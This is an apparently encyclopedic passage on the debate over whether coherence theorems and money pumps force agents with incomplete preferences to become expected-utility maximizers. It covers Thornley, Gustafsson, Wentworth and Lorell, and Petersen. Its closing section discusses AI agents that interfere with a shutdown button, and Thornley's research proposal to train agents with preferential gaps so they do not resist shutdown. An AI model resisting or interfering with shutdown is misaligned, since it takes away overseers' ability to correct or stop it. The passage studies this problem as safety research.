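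This example meets the request for concrete behaviour, but not Yudkowsky's request for a powerful agent that steers the future. However, Premise 1 also covers weak agents, and the example does not depend on the agent being weak.

Yudkowsky aimed his counterexample at the title, but if it had worked, it would have largely established Premise 1. So not everyone in the discussion accepted Thornley's substantive claim. The counterexample fails because it requires agents not only to avoid dominated strategies but also to accept every swap they have no preference against. A theorem with that extra assumption would be a coherence theorem only in the broad sense.

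### Gustafsson's forcing pump

The day after the post appeared, Gustafsson objected on the EA Forum that Thornley's policy gives up *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. At step 2 of the pump, the agent can no longer get A, so if it refuses A− because it once turned down A, it is letting a sunk cost guide its choice. Gustafsson classed the policy as a form of *resolute choice*, in which an agent sticks to an earlier plan. He had already argued against that approach in his book.

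Gustafsson also uses separability to build a money pump that forces the agent's choices. He starts from the two-step case. Giving up A and then taking A− is irrational, because the agent knowingly ends up with something worse than the A it could have kept. If a series of choices is irrational, he argues, at least one choice in it must be irrational. By separability, it cannot be the choice of A− over B, so it must be the decision to give up A. Whether that decision is rational cannot depend on what the agent does later. It is therefore irrational to give up A for a choice between A− and B, even if the agent then takes B.

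This precautionary rule leads to a pump with four steps. At each of the first three, the agent can take what is on offer and stop, or continue. At the fourth, it chooses between the original egg and the album minus a dollar.

| Step | The agent can stop with | If it goes on, it may end up with | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or the album | Stop |
| 2 | Egg minus $2 | The album | Either |
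| 3 | Album | Egg, or album minus $1 | Stop |
| 4 | Egg | Album minus $1 | Either |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. At step 4 the agent has a preferential gap between the options, so it might choose either. At step 3, going on could leave the agent with the album minus a dollar and offers nothing it prefers to the album, so the rule requires it to stop. Step 2 is then a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and the agent has a preferential gap between those too. At step 1, going on could leave the agent with the egg minus two dollars and offers nothing it prefers to the egg minus one. The rule therefore requires it to pay the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing the first three offers and choosing the egg at the end.

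An agent following Thornley's policy can do that. Because it turned down the album at step 3, it will not take the album minus a dollar at step 4, so it can safely go on.

A LessWrong commenter also found the precautionary rule unconvincing in itself, because an agent that can make the harmless choice later has no need to avoid the situation now. The commenter suspected that the rule seems plausible because people treat preferential gaps as ties. If an apple and a banana were equally good, a small risk of getting a worse banana would be a reason to take the good banana now instead of going on to a choice between the apple and the worse banana. But if the agent cannot compare apples with bananas, there is no tie for the small risk to break. Gustafsson discusses a related objection, that an agent needs no precaution if it is certain how it will break the deadlock later. He replies that his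 argument does not depend on what the agent expects to do, and that a binding tie-breaking rule would violate separability. His argument therefore depends mainly on separability.

Gustafsson's book discusses a plan much like Thornley's, which he calls "the Conservative Approach". On this approach, you follow the plan you adopted as long as you do not prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson accepts that this never requires acting against a preference, and that it would block his money-pump argument for Completeness if rationality required it. He denies that rationality does, arguing that it is hard to see what would be irrational about deviating from the plan if you don't prefer following it to deviating.

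Thornley replies that he does not need deviation to be irrational, because the coherence argument is a forecast about AI agents, not a norm of rationality. The forecast depends on a different version of separability, which says that advanced agents' choices will not depend on options they can no longer reach. That version is false if any advanced agent follows the policy. In the exchange with Gustafsson, Thornley was willing to grant that an agent at step 2 has no reason to rule out A−, and claimed only that it might rule it out anyway.

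Gustafsson also objected that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because an agent can avoid them equally well by completing its preferences. Thornley answered that this reverses the burden of proof. The coherence argument is that agents must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies, so a second way to avoid them is enough to defeat it. Gustafsson saw no reason why AI agents would be less likely than others to judge choices only by the outcomes still possible. Thornley replied that most humans do not judge choices this way, and that AI agents could have better memories of their past decisions. Gustafsson responded that many people may simply be irrational.

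Thornley has the stronger argument on Premise 1. Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, his conclusion would not show that agents with gaps in their preferences are bound to lose anything. But a claim about what agents might do is a weak basis for predicting what they will do. Another commenter observed, and Thornley agreed, that to avoid dominated strategies an agent needs either complete preferences or the policy, along with foresight about its trades. The argument so far gives no reason to expect that developers will build, or training will produce, agents that follow the policy.

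### The side dispute about Transitivity

Thornley objected that Yudkowsky's penny-a-trade money pump, like Shah's theorem, rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C could avoid a cycle but still violate Transitivity, either by being indifferent between A and C or by having a preferential gap between them.

A commenter then gave a money pump for indifference. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B and pays another dollar for A. Because it is indifferent between A and C, it prefers C plus a dollar to A, so it accepts a dollar to go back to C. It ends up with C and one dollar less. Thornley accepted that this pump works against indifference but noted that it does not work against preferential gaps.

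Another commenter proposed a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Given a choice between A and C, the agent will sometimes pick C, then pay a penny to get B and a second penny to get A, which it could have had for nothing. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that picking C leads to A minus two pennies, and would pick A instead. But he added that he had become less convinced that AI agents would know their trades in advance. Without that knowledge the money pump seems to work, so "maybe" there is reason to expect advanced agents to have transitive preferences after all.

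The commenter followed up with a variant in which choosing A at the start costs a penny. The agent with foresight pays, because it prefers losing one penny to losing two. Yet if the later trades were unavailable and A were free, it would sometimes pick C, so it seems to be paying to have fewer options. Thornley called the behaviour weird and was inclined to call it irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settles on something worse than another available option. He still thought there were probably no money pumps for Transitivity, but said the claim he really wanted to defend was the one about Completeness.

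Gustafsson's argument for Transitivity does not settle the matter, because it assumes Completeness. But Thornley's case against Premise 1 can succeed even if he is wrong on this point, because his proof already assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and the agent with the egg and the album satisfies that assumption.

His doubt about advance knowledge also applies to the proof for the policy, which assumes such knowledge. An agent without that knowledge can still refuse A− after giving up A. But it can also turn down one good after another in the hope of something better, until every remaining option is worse than something it refused. An agent with complete preferences could suffer the same loss, so the loss would not show that preferential gaps were at fault.

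## Whether such agents end up maximizing expected utility anyway

An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies, but this would matter little if it ended up acting like an expected-utility maximizer anyway. Thornley told a commenter that he mainly wanted to argue against the thought that, even if developers build a powerful agent that does not maximize expected utility, the coherence arguments make it likely that the agent will later become one that does.

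### How the agent looks from outside

Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong commenter, objected that an agent following Thornley's policy has incomplete preferences only internally. An observer sees an agent that sticks to its past choices and, after enough of them, seems to have complete preferences. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so if a utility function describes what an agent does, it doesn't matter how the agent decides.

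Thornley replied that coherence arguments need an assumption about what an agent's preferences are about. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is wasting money, and we can expect it to change its behaviour. But if it cares about sequences of trades, it may be getting what it wants. Without such an assumption, any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't use the argument to predict what the agent will do.

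With that assumption in place, Thornley argued, preferential gaps show up in behaviour. His test uses an agent that prefers A plus a dollar to A:

1. Given a choice between A and B, the agent picks A.
2. Offered B in exchange for A, it accepts.
3. Offered A plus a dollar in exchange for B, it refuses.

The first two steps suggest that the agent prefers neither A nor B. An indifferent agent would accept the third offer because the extra dollar would break the tie, so an agent that refuses must have a preferential gap. Thornley's policy allows all three choices, since B is no worse than anything the agent has turned down.

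A commenter on a similar example pointed out that a utility maximizer doesn't have to take the shortest route to what it wants. An agent that likes B best can pick A first if it knows it can get B at step 2. The test therefore works only if the agent doesn't expect the later offers or faces the choices as separate problems. Suppose the agent prefers A plus a dollar to A. If, in separate problems, it sometimes picks A over B and sometimes picks B over A plus a dollar, no utility function fits its choices.

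Steiner's point about memory is partly right. Once the agent has turned down the egg, it must act as if it prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar. Thornley conceded that the agent's preferences can become "functionally complete" in this way, and said this happens exactly when, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent has turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the two. He thought this might take a very long time or never happen. It cannot happen if the egg and the album are the two best things the agent could ever get, because there is nothing better than either for it to turn down.

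Another commenter suggested that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it rolled a die to choose a utility function before each game and then maximized that function. Thornley thought this sounded right and said it roughly matched a known theorem.

The geometry behind the Complete Class Theorem shows why. Suppose a finite list of utility functions represents the agent's preferences, so that it prefers one plan to another if the first does at least as well on every function and better on at least one. These functions can take the place of states in the theorem. If the agent can mix plans at random, then for any undominated plan, there are nonnegative weights on the functions that give that plan the highest weighted sum. This weighted sum is itself a utility function, and the plan maximizes the expected value of that function.

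Steiner and Bushnaq are therefore right about any single problem that the agent foresees in full, provided it can mix plans. Some utility function will fit what it does. But the agent's preferences don't determine which function, and the agent may act on a different one the next time it faces the same problem.

### Trades the agent does not foresee

Thornley's revised policy no longer applies once the agent learns something new. Read literally, this revision slows the drift towards complete preferences, because earlier refusals no longer restrict the agent's choices. But it also weakens the protection against money pumps. If the agent sees an unrelated coin land heads between the two steps of the pump, the policy no longer stops it from taking the egg minus a dollar. A rule for choosing whole plans avoids this problem, because the agent decides in advance what it will do after each result.

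Planning is harder if the agent doesn't know which trades are coming. Because of this, Thornley said that "maybe" advanced agents will have transitive preferences. He added that other considerations pointed the other way, and that the philosopher Adam Bales was discussing them in a paper in progress.

In 2024 a commenter used uncertainty to argue for Completeness. If the future contains many chance events, the agent might run into many kinds of money pumps. It must then complete its preferences in advance or risk following a dominated strategy.

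Thornley replied that the agent needs only a model of what might happen. Suppose it can keep the egg or take the album, and taking the album brings a 50% chance of a later offer to swap it for the egg plus a dollar. If the agent expects to accept such an offer with probability p, then taking the album amounts to a lottery that yields the egg plus a dollar with probability 0.5p and the album otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with the egg and take whichever it prefers. If it prefers neither, neither choice is dominated. The same method works for larger problems. If the model leaves out a trade, the agent may miss a gain without knowing it, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

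The commenter answered that keeping the egg is dominated after all. An agent that takes the album and accepts any later offer gets the egg plus a dollar half the time, which beats the egg. The rest of the time it gets the album, which is not worse than the egg. This assumes that an agent must prefer an option that is better in some states and not worse in any other. Thornley showed that, for an agent with preferential gaps, this principle leads in a circle:

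- The album beats a coin flip between the album minus a dollar and the egg plus a dollar.
- That coin flip beats the egg.
- The egg beats a coin flip between the egg minus a dollar and the album plus a dollar.
- That coin flip beats the album.

He also gave an example in which the principle seems wrong. An agent scores careers for love and money but has no exact exchange rate between them, so its weight on love ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the rest goes to money. Accountancy scores 0 for love and 10 for money, and music scores 10 for love and 0 for money. A gamble offers a 90% chance of music and a 10% chance of a slightly better-paid accountancy job, which scores 11 for money. Its expected scores are 9 for love and 1.1 for money. With the higher weight on love, the gamble is worth 5.84 and accountancy 4, but with the lower weight, the gamble is worth 4.26 and accountancy 6. The agent can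 reasonably have no preference between them, although the principle requires it to prefer the gamble.

The commenter eventually accepted that an agent that settles on a whole plan is immune to money pumps, but still thought it would behave just like an agent with complete preferences. The geometry implies this for a single foreseen problem.

Uncertainty does create a problem for agents with preferential gaps. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* proposes an axiom on which an agent that prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences satisfy this axiom, but the axiom conflicts with Independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. The argument that agents with gaps can plan safely around chance events relied on Independence, so such agents may have to violate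 the axiom. Violating it makes their preferences look odder but doesn't expose them to a sure loss.

### Wentworth and Lorell's contract

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), argued that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. Wentworth had earlier held that such agents need not follow dominated strategies, and he now said that this was wrong. Their example treats the agent as a committee of two, John and David, who share a pizza and value the toppings differently:

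| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David get a few random offers to swap their pizza for another, and either can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy and may be left with mushroom.

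They can fix this with a contract. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. This completes the committee's preferences. If one kind of swap is likely to come up more often than the other, the contract could hurt one of them, so they let chance decide whether each promise binds. As a simplified example, suppose John's promise would turn 10 in every 100 pizzas from mushroom to anchovy, and David's would turn 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. If John's promise always binds and David's binds half the time, the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 10 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni.

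According to Wentworth and Lorell, an agent can make this kind of gain whenever it prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. They show that if this pattern never occurs, a utility function represents the agent's preferences. They conclude that only a utility maximizer has nothing to gain from such a contract. They present the argument as a sketch and acknowledge several weak points. For example, John and David must have the same beliefs about future offers, and they ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract.

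Thornley's main objection was that the argument considers only one decision rule, the veto, which is short-sighted. He proposed a different one, the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well on all the agent's utility functions and better on at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. An agent that follows this rule and sees that it can go from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni will not stay with mushroom, so it doesn't need a contract. A short-sighted agent would gain from a contract but doesn't notice this, so it is under no pressure to change.

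Thornley added that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences may not help much. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B and could be in either of two money pumps. In the first, choosing B would later let it get A+, and in the second, choosing A would later let it get B+. If they are equally likely, the agent misses an improvement half the time, whichever option it commits to. If the first pump has a probability of 60%, committing to B reduces the chance of a miss to 40%, but only foresight can reduce it to zero.

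Part of Wentworth and Lorell's argument survives this reply. Suppose the agent can either keep the egg or take the album and have a 50% chance of later being offered the egg plus a dollar. Keeping the egg is undominated, and so is taking the album and refusing any later offer. But if the agent tosses a coin to choose between these two plans, it has an equal chance of ending up with the egg or the album. By taking the album and accepting any offer, it would have an equal chance of ending up with the egg plus a dollar or the album, which is better by Independence. So an agent that chooses at random between undominated plans can do worse on average than it needs to. The Caprice Rule prevents this only if the agent counts its own coin tosses as part of the plan.

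This matters because developers and training processes evaluate agents by their average results. Thornley accepted that a far-sighted designer might give a short-sighted agent complete preferences, and that ordinary training might make this hard to avoid. But he pointed out that this differs from the traditional conclusion that advanced agents complete their own preferences to avoid losses. Designers could also choose to leave an agent's preferences incomplete.

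Another difficulty, Thornley admitted, is that the agent may not care whether it keeps its gaps. An agent that prefers x to y has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, because it would then choose y. An agent with a gap between x and y has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference between them, because it doesn't now object to choosing either. Thornley considered training the agent to value its current pattern of preferences, but said he would not want to rely on this.

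### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) replied to Wentworth and Lorell with formal proofs. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave the choice open. The proofs use a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent picks a plan that its preferences allow and that no other allowed plan strictly dominated at an earlier step.

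The theorems don't require transitive preferences. They assume only that no chain of weak preferences that leads back to its starting point contains a strict preference. Petersen shows that the rule works for three kinds of planner:

- A naive planner chooses its favourite plan afresh at each step. The rule makes it invulnerable under certainty, and also under uncertainty if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
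- A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and reasons backwards from them. The rule protects it even without that restriction on probabilities.
- A resolute planner sticks to its original plan, so it never carries out a plan that looked worse at the start.

When Wentworth suggested that examples with small decision trees might be misleading, Petersen replied that the results make no assumption about the size of the tree. The results do assume that some tree correctly represents the agent's problem and that the agent follows the rule.

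Petersen also asks whether the rule gradually makes an agent act as if its preferences were complete. For agents that have considered every possible future, Petersen argues on conceptual grounds that it does not. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay all along, since either plan was acceptable at the start.

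Petersen's theorems cover agents that come across possibilities they had never considered, in problems without chance events. The agent's preferences do not become more complete unless new options appear. Even then, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete the preferences can become, and some sets of options always remain unranked.

These results refute the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies, but the example of the mule would not satisfy everyone. Wentworth asked what preferences an agent following the rule *reveals* through its choices, since these may differ from the preferences it started with. If an agent's whole life is one decision problem that it foresees and plans for at the start, its behaviour may never show that it could have chosen another plan.

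### Other reasons to expect utility maximizers

Some critics thought the coherence argument had never been the main reason to use expected utility theory. In a LessWrong review of Thornley's post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the post an attack on a "weak man". In Kosoy's view, the real argument is that people want AI to achieve goals and worry about AI with bad ones, so they need a useful mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Kosoy considered the coherence theorems moderate evidence for expected utility, because their assumptions fit common intuitions about pursuing goals rationally. Kosoy saw stronger evidence in the success of fields built on expected utility, such as control theory, learning theory and game theory, and thought a convincing critic would have to show where these fields fail because of it and how an alternative does better.

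Thornley agreed with much of this but denied that he was quibbling. He said the argument he attacked had long been prominent on LessWrong and that its failure makes incomplete preferences worth trying as a safety measure. His position is compatible with Kosoy's evidence, which supports expected utility as a tool for studying goal-directed systems, because it can be a good tool for that without describing every system that people could build.

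Rohin Shah had likewise said in the original debate that some plausible arguments for expecting AI to be goal-directed do not rest on coherence.

Wentworth moved closer to Thornley in 2024. He still thought that Thornley's arguments were "not quite right in a few ways", but said they were close to an important and correct claim, that none of the classic theorems shows that a *powerful* agent must maximize expected utility in any nontrivial sense. The theorems assume properties that powerful agents do not obviously have. Proving that powerful agents must maximize expected utility would first require a good mathematical definition of a powerful agent. Wentworth's best guess was to define power as the ability to push distant parts of the world into a small number of states, which he had argued is equivalent to maximizing a utility function. He also knew of no theorem about agents that are only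 approximately coherent, as real ones would be.

Thornley never claimed that future AI systems will have incomplete preferences. He wrote in 2024 that agents trained in standard ways might still be representable as expected-utility maximizers, for reasons other than coherence arguments, and that agents that can't be represented this way could still be dangerous.

### The shutdown proposal

This question matters in practice because Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to formally describe a useful agent that would let people shut it down, and did not succeed. Thornley thinks they failed because they considered only agents with complete preferences, which will often prefer either that someone presses the shutdown button or that nobody does. Either preference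 gives an agent a reason to interfere with the button.

Under the proposal, the agent has preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but preferential gaps between those in which it shuts down at different times. It can then refuse to give up anything to make an early shutdown less likely, even if a late shutdown would come with a slightly better result. An agent with complete preferences cannot behave like this. If it would not give up anything to shift probability between A and B, it must be indifferent between them. If the same is true of A and B+, a slightly improved B, it must also be indifferent between B and B+, which contradicts its preference for B+.

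Thornley limits this claim to cases where the available trades do not form a money pump. Suppose the agent foresees one trade that shifts probability from B to A and another that shifts the same amount from A to B+. Together, they turn some of its chance of B into a chance of B+, so the agent should pay for both if the price is low enough. The proposal therefore depends on how often such combinations arise when shutdown is one of the options.

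In 2024 Thornley said he and his co-authors had experimental results suggesting the training strategy was promising. Kosoy asked whether, if such an agent built another agent, the new one would have the same gaps. If the first agent doesn't care whether it keeps its own gaps, it may not try to pass them on.
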